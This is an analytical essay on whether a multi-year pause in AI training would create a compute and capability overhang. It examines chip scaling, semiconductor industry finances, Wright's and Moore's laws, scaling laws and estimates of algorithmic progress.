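People who expect progress to continue have answers to each of these points. The names of chip generations overstate how small the parts are. "3-nanometer" is a marketing label, and the gates in such chips are several times longer than that, so they are not yet at the thermal limit. Other materials could allow smaller gates than silicon does. A team at Tsinghua University in Beijing has reported a working transistor with a 0.34-nanometer gate, though making one in a laboratory is much easier than making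 billions on a chip. On power, designers run the fastest chips well above their most efficient speed, so they can get more work out of the same electricity by adding transistors and running all of them a little slower.

Designers can also improve chips without shrinking the transistors, for example by stacking them in layers, although stacks are harder to cool. Constantin thought that stacking and better packaging could raise density at least tenfold by 2030, and that chips built specifically for AI could be up to ten times faster. More exotic replacements for the transistor, such as optical switches, are further away. Optical switches can be very fast, but they have to be hundreds of nanometers wide.

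The record since 2011 supports the optimists' view of the next few years. If the estimates of transistor costs are right, the original form of Moore's law ended more than a decade ago, yet AI hardware still became 37 times more cost-effective between 2016 and 2025. But that record is weaker evidence about the 2030s, because part of the improvement came from steps that designers can take only once or a few times, such as dropping to 8-bit arithmetic or specializing a chip for AI. In Constantin's more pessimistic scenario, chip speeds stop improving by 2030. A five-year pause starting in 2027 would last until 2032, past the dates when she and Gargini expected chips to reach physical limits.

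## Whether hardware would keep growing during a pause

Chips might stop improving during a long pause because of physical limits or a lack of money. Chip companies pay for research and factories out of sales, and AI now accounts for a large part of those sales. A pause could therefore slow hardware progress too. The size of the slowdown would depend on which sales the pause stopped and how long companies kept investing without them.

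### Who pays for better chips

Nvidia depends almost completely on AI. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, data centers brought in $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion in revenue, or 93%. Its other products brought in $8.2 billion. Even if they cost nothing to make, that would not cover Nvidia's operating expenses of $9.2 billion, which include research, sales and administration.

TSMC, which manufactures chips for Nvidia and many other companies, has a wider range of customers. 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese-language account of TSMC's October call with investors, reported that high-performance computing made up 68% of revenue in the third quarter and smartphones 21%. That category is much wider than AI, since it also includes personal computers, tablets, game consoles and base stations. TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) reported that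 AI accelerators, the chips that perform most of the computation in training and inference, made up a high-teens percentage of revenue in 2025, when high-performance computing as a whole made up 58%. If accelerators account for all of the category's gain since then, their share is now close to 30%. If their sales grew only at the rate TSMC forecast in January, in the mid-to-high fifties of percent a year, their share is about a fifth.

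On either estimate, TSMC could lose all its accelerator business and still have as much revenue as it did in 2025. It expects revenue to grow 44% in 2026, to about $176 billion. Without accelerators, $123 billion to $141 billion of that would remain, compared with $122 billion in 2025. This comparison understates the harm to TSMC, because it is building nearly 20 factories for customers it expects to have later.

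AI's share is harder to separate out at the memory makers, since AI data centers buy ordinary server memory and storage drives as well as HBM. Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, reported that growing sales of all three took SK hynix's revenue to 104.6 trillion won in the third quarter, up 328% from a year earlier. HBM sales depend on AI almost as much as Nvidia's do, since four American chip designers used over 90% of HBM in 2025. Garg (2026), in *SK Hynix invests in EUV as AI boom tightens conventional DRAM supply*, described how memory makers had moved capacity from conventional DRAM to HBM. If AI orders fell, however, they could move some of it back, and makers of phones and computers would welcome the extra supply.

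These companies spend little on research compared with what they earn. TSMC spent NT$246.4 billion (about $8 billion) on research in 2025, which was 6.5% of its revenue and 21% more than in 2024. SK hynix spent 6.7 trillion won ($4.4 billion), up 35%, according to *SK hynix spends $4.4 bil. on R&D* (2026), in The Korea Times. Its operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 alone was 12 times that amount. In its latest quarter, Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, three times its operating expenses. These companies could pay for several years of research out of recent profits, though shareholders might object to research for a market that governments had closed.

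Factories cost much more than research. Over five years, TSMC spent $30 billion on research and $167 billion on capital investment. A company that had to economize during a pause would save far more by postponing factories than by dismissing researchers. A pause would therefore be more likely to slow growth in the number of chips than improvements in their quality, and the number of chips has contributed more than quality to the recent growth of compute.

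### When a major customer leaves

Writing for AI Impacts, Heninger argued that a ban would slow hardware growth by removing demand. He contrasted AI with very fast cars, one of his historical cases, which make up almost none of the market for jet engines. His argument is stronger now than in 2023, because AI now accounts for nearly all of the leading GPU company's sales.

The main reply is that companies could still run AI models commercially under a ban on training. People would keep using existing models, and companies would keep buying chips to run them. At the end of 2025, the five leading developers used about 38% of the AI chips in operation. That share covered research, training and inference, so their training runs used less than 38%. The developers could use chips they no longer needed for training to serve customers.

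Demand for new hardware also exceeds supply. 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, reported that SK hynix's customers want more than twice as much memory as it can supply. If those requests are accurate, demand could fall by half and the company would still sell everything it makes. Buyers tend to exaggerate their needs during a shortage, but SK hynix also has agreements with 14 customers that cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The agreements usually last five years and require deposits. A government ban might let some customers out of their contracts, but a ban on training alone would give them less reason to leave.

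This reply is most convincing for the first year or two of a pause. SK hynix expects the big cloud companies to raise their capital spending by more than 60% in 2027, and part of that spending depends on the expectation that models will improve. If models stopped improving, competitors would catch up with the leaders and prices would fall toward the cost of running the models. Better algorithms would also reduce the compute needed per answer. Cheaper answers would attract more use, so demand for chips could still rise, but investors would have less reason to pay for another doubling every year. High sales with slower growth seem more likely than a collapse or a continuation of the boom.

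Weak demand would also cause at least a one-time drop in chip prices. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so its products cost it about a quarter of what customers pay. If it had unsold chips, it could cut prices almost fourfold before selling below cost. That is more than the gain from three years of price-performance growth at 35% a year, which is about 2.5-fold. Buyers could therefore get more compute per dollar during a slump even if engineers made no progress. However, competition might lower Nvidia's prices even without a pause, in which case the pause would account for only part of the reduction.

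### Progress with time and progress with production

Whether a fall in sales would slow technical progress depends on what causes the progress. Under a generalized form of Moore's law, the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year:

*c*(*t*) = *c*(0) × e^(−*mt*)

Here *c* is the cost of a unit, *t* is time in years and *m* is the rate of improvement. Sales do not appear in the formula. The alternative is Wright's law, named after Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer who studied the cost of building airplanes in 1936. Under this law, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

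*c* = *a* × *x*^(−*w*)

*x* is cumulative production (the total number of units manufacturers have ever made), *a* is the cost of the first unit, and *w* measures how much manufacturers learn from making more. If *w* is 0.32, each doubling of *x* cuts the cost per unit by about 20%.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these two laws and four others on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy technologies. For many different years, they fitted each law to the data up to that year and compared its predictions of later costs with the actual costs. Wright's law gave the best predictions, but Moore's law was very close behind.

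The near tie has a simple explanation, which Devendra Sahal had given in 1979. Suppose that cumulative production grows exponentially, so that *x* = *x*(0) × e^(*gt*). Substituting this into Wright's formula gives

*c* = *a* × *x*(0)^(−*w*) × e^(−*wgt*)

This is Moore's law with *m* = *wg*. As long as production grows at a steady rate, both formulas give the same curve, so such data cannot show which is right. Nagy and colleagues found that production of most of their technologies had grown roughly exponentially. Their test is therefore good evidence that technological progress is predictable under normal conditions, but it provides little evidence about what happens when production suddenly stops growing.

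A pause would break the steady growth and separate the two laws. The total number of AI chips ever sold, in H100 equivalents, tripled in 2025. Suppose that it had been tripling every year while price-performance grew 1.35-fold. Wright's law then fits with *w* = ln 1.35 / ln 3, or about 0.27. After a three-year pause, the laws give these results:

| AI chip sales during the pause | Cumulative production | Compute per dollar under Moore's law | Compute per dollar under Wright's law |
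|---|---|---|---|
| Keep tripling every year | × 27 | × 2.5 | × 2.5 |
| Stay at the level of the year before | × 3 | × 2.5 | × 1.35 |
| Fall to half that level | × 2 | × 2.5 | × 1.2 |
| Stop | × 1 | × 2.5 | × 1 |

Under Wright's law, progress slows sharply even if sales stay level. Cumulative production then takes three years to triple instead of one, so manufacturers need three years to make the progress they used to make in one.

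Wright's law is limited as a guide to policy because causation could run the other way. Lower costs lead customers to buy more, so costs would fall as cumulative production rose even if manufacturers learned nothing from production. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, avoided this problem by studying American military production in the Second World War, when the government ordered weapons because it needed them, not because they had become cheaper. They attributed about half of the fall in costs to experience and about half to the passage of time. If the same split applied to AI chips, three years of level sales would give about 1.8 times the compute per dollar, between the 1.35 and 2.5 in the table.

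The table also treats AI chips as a separate technology, but they are only partly separate. TSMC makes phone processors and AI accelerators with the same equipment, and its engineers learn from both. AI took only about 12% of the most advanced logic dies in 2025, so most of this learning would continue if AI orders stopped. Much less learning would continue in HBM and advanced packaging, because their makers would lose nearly all their customers. During a pause, transistors would probably follow something closer to Moore's law, while memory and packaging for AI would follow something closer to Wright's law.

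### The research behind Moore's law

Sustaining Moore's law has taken a growing amount of research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated an effective number of researchers by dividing semiconductor companies' total research spending by the wages of skilled workers. That number grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while transistor density kept growing at about 35% a year. Each researcher in 2014 therefore contributed about one eighteenth as much to the growth rate as a researcher in 1971, an average fall in productivity of nearly 7% a year.

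The figures imply that if spending on chips stopped growing for a short time, improvement would slow but continue, although some people conclude that it would soon stop. Suppose that each year's growth is proportional to that year's research effort, and that a pause freezes the effort. The growth rate then falls by about 7% of its previous value each year, which halves it in about ten years. A technology that would have become 2.5 times better in three years becomes about 2.2 times better over the same three years, or about 1.5 times better if companies cut research by half.

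A cut in research would also take years to affect chips. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that developing a new manufacturing process, building capacity for it and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years. TSMC plans volume production of its next major process, A14, in 2028 and of two improved versions in 2029. During a pause from 2027 to 2030, manufacturers would mostly introduce processes for which they had already done much of the research. If they cut research in 2027, this would mainly harm the processes of the early 2030s, after AI development had resumed. Chips might therefore improve almost as much as usual during a short pause, then more slowly for a period afterwards.

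But new processes provide only part of the improvement in AI chips. Compared with TSMC's current 2-nanometer process, A14 will fit close to 20% more onto a chip and run 10% to 15% faster at the same power. Together, these gains amount to about 35% more work from the same area, roughly three years after the 2-nanometer process entered volume production. AI chips can gain more than this because many of them still use older processes, but most of a 2.5-fold gain would have to come from chip design, memory, packaging or lower prices. Designers release new AI chips much more often than TSMC releases new processes, so a loss of funding would slow these other improvements sooner.

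### Three years under three kinds of pause

The kind of pause matters more than the choice between Moore's law and Wright's law. A government could ban only the training of more capable models. It could also ban new AI data centers, or stop the production of AI chips as well, as the strictest treaty proposals to cap chips would.

Price-performance grows 1.35-fold a year, so after a three-year pause a dollar buys about 2.5 times (1.35³) as much compute. Without the pause, the compute used in the largest training runs would have grown 4.5-fold a year, or about 90-fold (4.5³) over the three years. Better price-performance accounts for only a factor of 2.5 of this growth. The remaining factor of 37 would come from buying more chips, using a larger share of them for the largest run, and running it for longer.

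An estimate of the overhang depends on how much of that factor of 37 would build up while developers were not allowed to train. Suppose the 4.5-fold annual growth is the product of threefold growth in the world's stock of AI chips and 1.5-fold growth in the share of the stock used in the largest run and the length of that run. Over three years, these give factors of 27 and about 3.4. Developers could make up the 3.4 quickly when the pause ended by using more of the existing chips for longer. The factor of 27 would require chips to have been made and installed during the pause.

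| Policy for three years | Stock of AI chips at the end | Largest possible run, at the old share and length | Largest possible run, with 3.4 times the share and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | × 27 | × 27 | × 90 |
| No training, chip sales keep growing | × 27 | × 27 | × 90 |
| No training, chip sales stay level | × 3 | × 3 | × 10 |
| No training or new data centers | × 1 to 2 | × 1 to 2 | × 3 to 7 |
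| No chip production either | × 0.7 to 0.9 | × 0.7 to 0.9 | × 2 to 3 |

If only training stops and chip sales keep growing at the old pace, nearly all the assumptions behind the worry about overhang hold. Developers resume with as much hardware as they would have had without the pause, and almost none of it sits idle in the meantime because it is running paid inference. If chip sales stay level instead, the stock grows threefold rather than 27-fold. The argument therefore depends heavily on forecasts of demand for existing models.

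A ban on new data centers would leave no space for most new chips. Owners could still replace old chips with new ones in existing buildings, up to the limit of the electricity supply. If energy efficiency keeps improving by 26% a year, the rate that Pilz and colleagues' figures imply, three years of replacement would at most double a building's compute. Few owners would replace all their chips, since most would be only a few years old. After the pause, developers could buy better chips but would have nowhere to install them on a large scale, so the extra compute would arrive gradually as they built new data centers.

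If AI chip production also stopped, the stock of chips would shrink as they failed. The last row of the table assumes that between 5% and 10% fail each year. Sales of phones and computers would still fund better transistors, and designers could still design new AI chips, but manufacturers would gain no experience of making them. After the pause, developers could still begin with a larger training run than before by moving chips over from inference, but they could have done the same on the day the pause began.

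The figures for a pause on training alone depend on developers being able to switch chips from inference to training. They can do this with most of today's hardware, since Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs handle both. But if nobody built for training for three years, companies would buy different hardware. A large training run needs very fast connections among many chips, whereas a company can serve customers from many smaller sites. AI agents also need more CPUs (ordinary processors), and TSMC reports that CPUs are becoming more important in AI data centers for this reason. CPUs are much less useful than accelerators for training large models. So a 27-fold increase in inference hardware might increase training capacity by noticeably less than 27-fold.

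A company that moved half of its chips to training would also have to turn customers away or raise its prices. Companies already make this trade-off, and a leading developer that feared losing its place after a pause might accept a large loss of income for a few months. Contracts with customers would delay the switch, but not for years.

### What decays during a pause

If performance per dollar grew 1.35-fold a year, a new chip bought at the end of a three-year pause would do about 2.5 times as much per dollar as one bought at the beginning. An idle chip would therefore lose value during the pause, but it would still perform as many operations per second as when it was new. Some chips would fail, but 86% would still work after three years if 5% failed each year, and 73% would if 10% did. Aging is therefore a good reason not to stockpile chips before a pause ends, but it does little to reduce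 an overhang that already exists.

Unbuilt factories would be a greater loss. In July 2026 TSMC announced another $100 billion of investment in Arizona, bringing its total there to $265 billion. Asked by an analyst about the timetable, Wei said it "will depend on the market situation." TSMC also converts 5-nanometer tools to 3-nanometer production to meet demand from AI, and if that demand disappeared it could use more of its capacity for other customers. Both are sensible ways for TSMC to protect itself, but they would leave fewer AI chips at the end of a pause. Restarting would take time even with a process that TSMC already uses. 张 reported that a 3-nanometer factory TSMC announced in October 2026 is due to begin volume production in the first half of 2028. A developer that wanted far more chips after the pause would therefore have to wait more than a year for any that depended on postponed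 factories.

Investors and staff would respond to what they expected governments to do next. Heninger pointed out for AI Impacts that young technologies depend on hype, because investors fund them long before they make a profit. Even a ban that governments call temporary can end the hype, since people may reasonably doubt that it will end on time, and investors can move their money quickly. This argument applies better to startups than to Nvidia or SK hynix, which already make enormous profits, but those profits come from customers who are spending heavily on the promise of future AI.

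Skilled people leave more slowly and are harder to get back. If a ban looks likely to last more than a few years, students choose other subjects and some existing staff change careers. Transistor engineers could keep their jobs, because phone companies would still want their work. The people who run the largest training runs have no such alternative. Under a ban on training alone, many of them could maintain large inference systems, but they would get no practice at coordinating hundreds of thousands of chips on one run. Heninger thought that venture capital might return quickly after a ban, but that rehiring these people would take longer.

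## What additional compute buys

Surplus hardware after a pause would speed up AI progress only to the extent that developers could turn compute into capability. They can do this by training larger models on more data, running more experiments to find better methods, or letting a trained model use more compute on each task.

Experiments use far more compute than final training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs and the other 90% into training that never directly shaped a released model. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar.

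### Larger training runs

A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. The loss measures how bad its predictions are. As training compute *C* grows, the loss falls along a curve that researchers call a scaling law:

*L*(*C*) = *L*₀ + *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

*L*₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The exponent *b* determines how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as compute increases. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured an exponent of 0.093 on small models. A 2022 study that it cites found 0.154 with different data.

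At the lower exponent, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.093), or about 0.81, a cut of 19%. At the higher exponent, the cut is 30%. If *L*₀ is 1.9 and the reducible loss starts at 1.0, total loss falls from 2.9 to between 2.6 and 2.7. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute at the higher exponent and about 1,700 times at the lower one.

These numbers are a poor guide to what a model can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a more practical measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long human experts need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from a task's length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

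### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

After pretraining, developers now train models with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL for its R1-Zero model, 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3, and xAI made a similar jump from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

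RL does not follow the same curve as pretraining. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study it and found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-curve:

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid / *C*)^*B*)

*R*₀ is the share at the start, *A* is the ceiling, *C*mid is the compute that gives half of the possible gain, and *B* sets the steepness. If *B* is 1, a developer gets 9% of the gain with a tenth of *C*mid, 50% with *C*mid, 91% with ten times *C*mid and 99% with a hundred times *C*mid. A tenfold increase in compute can therefore add 41 percentage points of the gain or only 8, depending on where the developer starts.

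*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that most developers run out of compute long before performance levels off. Until that point, performance rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of compute. Forecasts from this rule were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, but less reliable in coding and planning. A long pause could create a compute surplus well beyond that range.

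The ceiling also applies only to a given model, method and set of problems. Khatri and colleagues raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 just by using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer. They found higher ceilings for larger models, so extra hardware could help RL indirectly by letting developers start from a larger pretrained model.

Expanding RL took little extra compute while it was a small part of the total. Ten times as much RL raises total training compute by about a third if RL starts at 3.75% of pretraining compute, but multiplies the total by 5.5 if RL already uses as much as pretraining. The early 2026 forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, a chip shortage limits it much more than it did in 2024, so extra chips would help more.

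Training with RL also enabled models to benefit from longer reasoning, which uses inference compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move from ordinary to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though it made each answer much more expensive. More inference can often substitute for more training, but at a poor rate. Figures in Cunningham and colleagues imply that matching a tenfold increase in training compute takes between 9 and 90 times the inference compute. They warn that the underlying estimates are old and come from separate studies.

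After a pause, developers can use extra inference compute immediately, without waiting for a new model. If the pause applied only to training, they could also use it during the pause.

### Task length and the growth of compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked how much AI progress would slow if compute grew more slowly. Their model has two equations. In the first, a model's time horizon *Y* depends on effective compute, which is training compute *C* multiplied by algorithmic efficiency *A*:

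*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

In the second, algorithms improve because developers run experiments, which use compute *E*:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

A larger *β* means that ideas get harder to find faster as algorithms improve, and a larger *λ* means that extra experiments help more.

Let *g* stand for the growth rate of each quantity on a logarithmic scale, and let *γ* be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. The first equation gives

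*g*(*Y*) = *γ* × (*g*(*C*) + *g*(*A*))

Dividing the second equation by *A* shows that *g*(*A*) is proportional to *E*^*λ* / *A*^*β*. This ratio stays constant only if its top and bottom grow equally fast, so algorithmic progress settles at *g*(*A*) = (*λ*/*β*) × *g*(*E*). If developers also keep the same split between experiments and final training runs, both kinds of compute grow at a single rate, and

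*g*(*Y*) = *γ* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × *g*(compute)

The growth rate of the time horizon is a constant times *g*(compute), the growth rate of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves that of the time horizon. With the study's estimates of 0.454 for *γ* and 0.95 for *λ*/*β*, the constant is about 0.89. If compute grows fourfold a year, the time horizon grows about 3.4-fold. These growth rates are logarithmic, so halving the rate means compute grows twofold a year, and the time horizon grows about 1.8-fold.

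Algorithmic progress would take time to adjust to a change in compute growth. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that it adjusts within months when compute is growing fast, and somewhat more slowly otherwise. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) suggests a longer lag, perhaps two to three years, between a slowdown in compute and a slowdown in AI progress. The second equation implies that if compute stopped growing, algorithms would keep improving, but more and more slowly.

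The argument requires *γ* to be constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer this from the period between 2019 and 2025, when the time horizon doubled about every seven months and compute also grew at a steady rate. They then tested it on two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within a family, developers use nearly the same methods at every size, so differences in ability should come mainly from compute. For most comparisons, Whitfill and colleagues estimated time horizons from benchmark scores. They measured Llama directly, but less carefully than METR usually does.

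Across 30 data points and about four orders of magnitude of compute, a single slope explained 91% of the variation left after accounting for differences between models and benchmarks. The gains levelled off for the largest models. One likely reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text, which left the largest model with too little data for its size. Correcting for this raised the share of variation explained to 95% and gave the slope of 0.454. With the same algorithms, ten times the training compute therefore lets a model complete tasks about 2.8 times as long.

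The test supports the model but isn't conclusive, because it covers only two families. A curve that bends downward fits the data slightly better. With that curve, a given slowdown in compute growth causes longer delays, because each further gain in task length takes a larger increase in compute.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on press reports of OpenAI's spending plans up to 2030. In these plans, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and then more slowly. They forecast that AI will reach a time horizon of one month in 2033, rather than in 2029 as it would if the old trend continued. If the AI must succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after compute growth slows.

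These dates already look late. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 196 days since 2019, so the recent growth rate was about 50% higher than the long-run average. In the study's data, OpenAI's compute and time horizons had grown at nearly the same rate, about 3.3-fold a year. OpenAI's total compute then grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, a growth rate only about 16% higher, so compute alone does not seem to explain the acceleration. The rapid expansion of RL from a small base is a likely cause. The most recent measurements are less certain because METR had few tasks left that the newest models could not do.

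The most contestable assumption is that experiments are the only input to algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and note that it rules out a self-reinforcing acceleration in which AI systems do the research. When they include human researchers as an input, halving the growth of compute slows the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The result changes little because OpenAI's staff has grown much more slowly than its compute.

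Historical data cannot confirm the assumption, for the same reason that they cannot separate Moore's law from Wright's law. Compute, staff and time all advanced steadily together, so any of them could explain the steady progress in algorithms. If algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year regardless of compute, then a fall in compute growth from fourfold to twofold a year lowers the time horizon's growth rate by about a quarter rather than half.

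The table below applies the slope of 0.454 to several increases in training compute that would be possible after a three-year pause on training. The threefold increase assumes that chip sales stay level, and the 27-fold increase assumes that they keep growing as before. The rows for 10-fold and 90-fold add the effect of longer runs that use a larger share of the chips.

| Increase in training compute | Task length if algorithms stand still | Task length if algorithms improve threefold a year |
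|---|---|---|
| × 3 | × 1.6 | × 7 |
| × 10 | × 2.8 | × 13 |
| × 27 | × 4.5 | × 20 |
| × 90 | × 7.7 | × 34 |

With a doubling time of seven months, three years of uninterrupted progress would have made the tasks AI can complete about 35 times longer, close to the largest figure in the table. A 27-fold increase in hardware with no new algorithms is equivalent to only about 15 months of such progress. Whether a pause builds up a large surplus of capability therefore depends as much on algorithms as on chips.

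### How fast algorithms improve

According to the most widely used estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in pretraining falls by about two-thirds each year. The study compared hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023, and its rate adds up to a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over that period.

Other estimates are mostly higher, and all are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists central estimates from 3-fold to 20-fold a year. Its author's best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Whitfill and colleagues get 3.5-fold from their model, with a confidence interval from about 2 to 37.

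Companies rarely disclose how much compute they used, and comparisons between a few models can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, training efficiency would improve 240-million-fold in a year.

Estimates that agree may not support each other, because they may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this is true of three estimates that all come to roughly threefold or fourfold a year. One of them concerns the cost of running models rather than training them. The post attributes most of that gain to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one.

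The source of the efficiency gains is also unclear. At tenfold a year, efficiency would have risen a millionfold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet Epoch AI points out that the two models are not very different in design. Much of the gain may have come from better data, or from a few methods whose benefits grow with scale.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment from September 2026, supports the first explanation. The researchers trained small models using different combinations of publicly known training methods and public text datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Over the six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they made it about 15 times as efficient, or 1.57 times per year, which is much less than the product of the two separate gains.

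Gundlach and colleagues tested the second explanation. They removed well-known improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute, and all of them together gave less than a tenfold gain. Even with estimates from other research for methods they couldn't test, the total gain was less than 100-fold at small scale, far short of 22,000-fold.

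They then compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older kind of network. The Transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew, so its advantage depends on scale. If reducible loss falls as *C*^(−0.07) with an old method and as *C*^(−0.093) with a new one, the old method needs compute proportional to *C*^(0.093/0.07), or about *C*^1.33, to match the new one at compute *C*. Each tenfold increase in compute then roughly doubles the new method's advantage, even if nobody invents anything else.

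Gundlach and colleagues extend their measurements to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the level that the trend in training compute among notable models had reached by 2023. At that scale, they estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. The change from LSTMs to early Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and Chinchilla scaling, a better balance between model size and the amount of data, accounts for another factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At small scale, progress over the same period was only about 1.5-fold a year, close to the 1.57-fold in the data experiment.

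The experiments used less than 10¹⁸ FLOP, but the estimate extrapolates their results to runs more than 10,000 times as large. GPT-4, one of the leading models of the time, took over 1,000 times as much compute as those larger runs. *Algorithmic progress in language models* also allowed for changes in the scaling exponent and found that they contributed very little. But it relied on published results from models that differed in many ways at once, whereas Gundlach and colleagues controlled what they changed. Their evidence that some methods work better at scale is fairly strong, but the factor of 352 is much less certain.

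Gundlach and colleagues also studied progress only up to 2023 and did not study reinforcement learning. Epoch AI notes that models improved a lot in the year before its essay, with little growth in training compute. Better data explains that improvement more easily than methods that depend on scale.

### Finding a method and using it

If a method helps only in large training runs, limits on compute reduce its benefit. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that such limits, including regulatory ones, could substantially slow algorithmic progress. This is true while the limits last, but the effect of a pause also depends on whether researchers can find such methods without large runs. If they can, they could save the methods and apply them as soon as the pause ends.

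Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of a method that depends on scale:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Suppose capability is training compute, *T*, multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, *A*, but better algorithms help only until *A* reaches *T*. If both start at 10, capability is 100. During a pause *T* stays at 10, so capability stays at 100 however good the algorithms become. When the pause ends, *T* rises to 100. Capability then rises to 1,000 if researchers made no progress on algorithms during the pause, or to 10,000 if they raised *A* to 100. Methods that can be discovered without scale but need it to be useful would make the jump after a pause larger.

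*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, based on the experiments in each innovation's original paper. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100s. A quarter needed almost no training compute because they were faster ways to do the same calculation, though testing these at scale can require many chips.

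The Transformer is on the list. Barnett estimates that the experiments in the original 2017 paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight GPUs. One H100 running at 30% of its peak speed could do that in about a day and a half. The Transformer, the most valuable method in Gundlach and colleagues' account, therefore took very little compute to develop, though most of its benefit came later, in much larger runs.

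Other methods were harder to find without scale. Before Chinchilla scaling, developers followed a 2020 study that recommended putting too much compute into larger models and too little into data. The study was wrong partly because its models were small. In the range it covered, its recipe and the better one performed almost equally well, so researchers limited to that range would have had trouble noticing the mistake. RL on language models also depended on better base models. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that RL began to work partly because models had become good enough to solve some problems unaided, which gave the training something to reward.

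Small experiments can also be misleading. Khatri and colleagues found that some RL methods that did better than others with little compute did worse with more. They could often detect this by fitting a curve to the early part of a run, so fewer full-scale tests are needed, but some still are.

Barnett's count leaves out failed experiments and most later tests at large scale, so it understates what researchers needed in practice. The total compute required also grew about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that needed a significant amount. If that continues, the typical such innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP, and the typical hardware will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s.

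Those amounts would still fit easily under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP on training runs, and they are far above the 10¹⁹ FLOP or less used in the experiments that found slow progress at small scale. Under such a cap, researchers could keep finding and partly testing new methods, and algorithms would probably improve at close to their usual rate. If a pause banned all training of new models, including small ones, algorithmic progress would mostly be limited to theory and faster ways of running existing models.

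Researchers would adapt to any limit between these extremes. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have favored algorithms that work well at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If they expected compute to stay scarce, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs. Those methods would improve AI during the pause, but they might raise the value of a sudden increase in compute afterwards by less than new methods usually do.

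### Why part of a surplus may go unused

Developers need more data to make good use of the extra compute. Under Chinchilla scaling, they increase a model's size and its training data in equal proportion, so 27 times the compute requires about 5.2 times the data. New text on the internet would not accumulate nearly that fast over three years. Developers can train on the same text several times, but *Pretraining progress is mostly data* notes that repeating text dozens of times works worse than training on a larger collection of lower average quality. The levelling off of Llama 3.1's largest model may be an example of what happens when compute grows but data does not.

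Models can write some of the missing data. Under a pause that allowed inference, companies could use their growing stock of chips to produce and check training material for later and to prepare more problems for RL. Nobody has shown publicly how far synthetic data can replace new text. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) looks for strong data limits and concludes that data would slow very rapid progress but not stop it.

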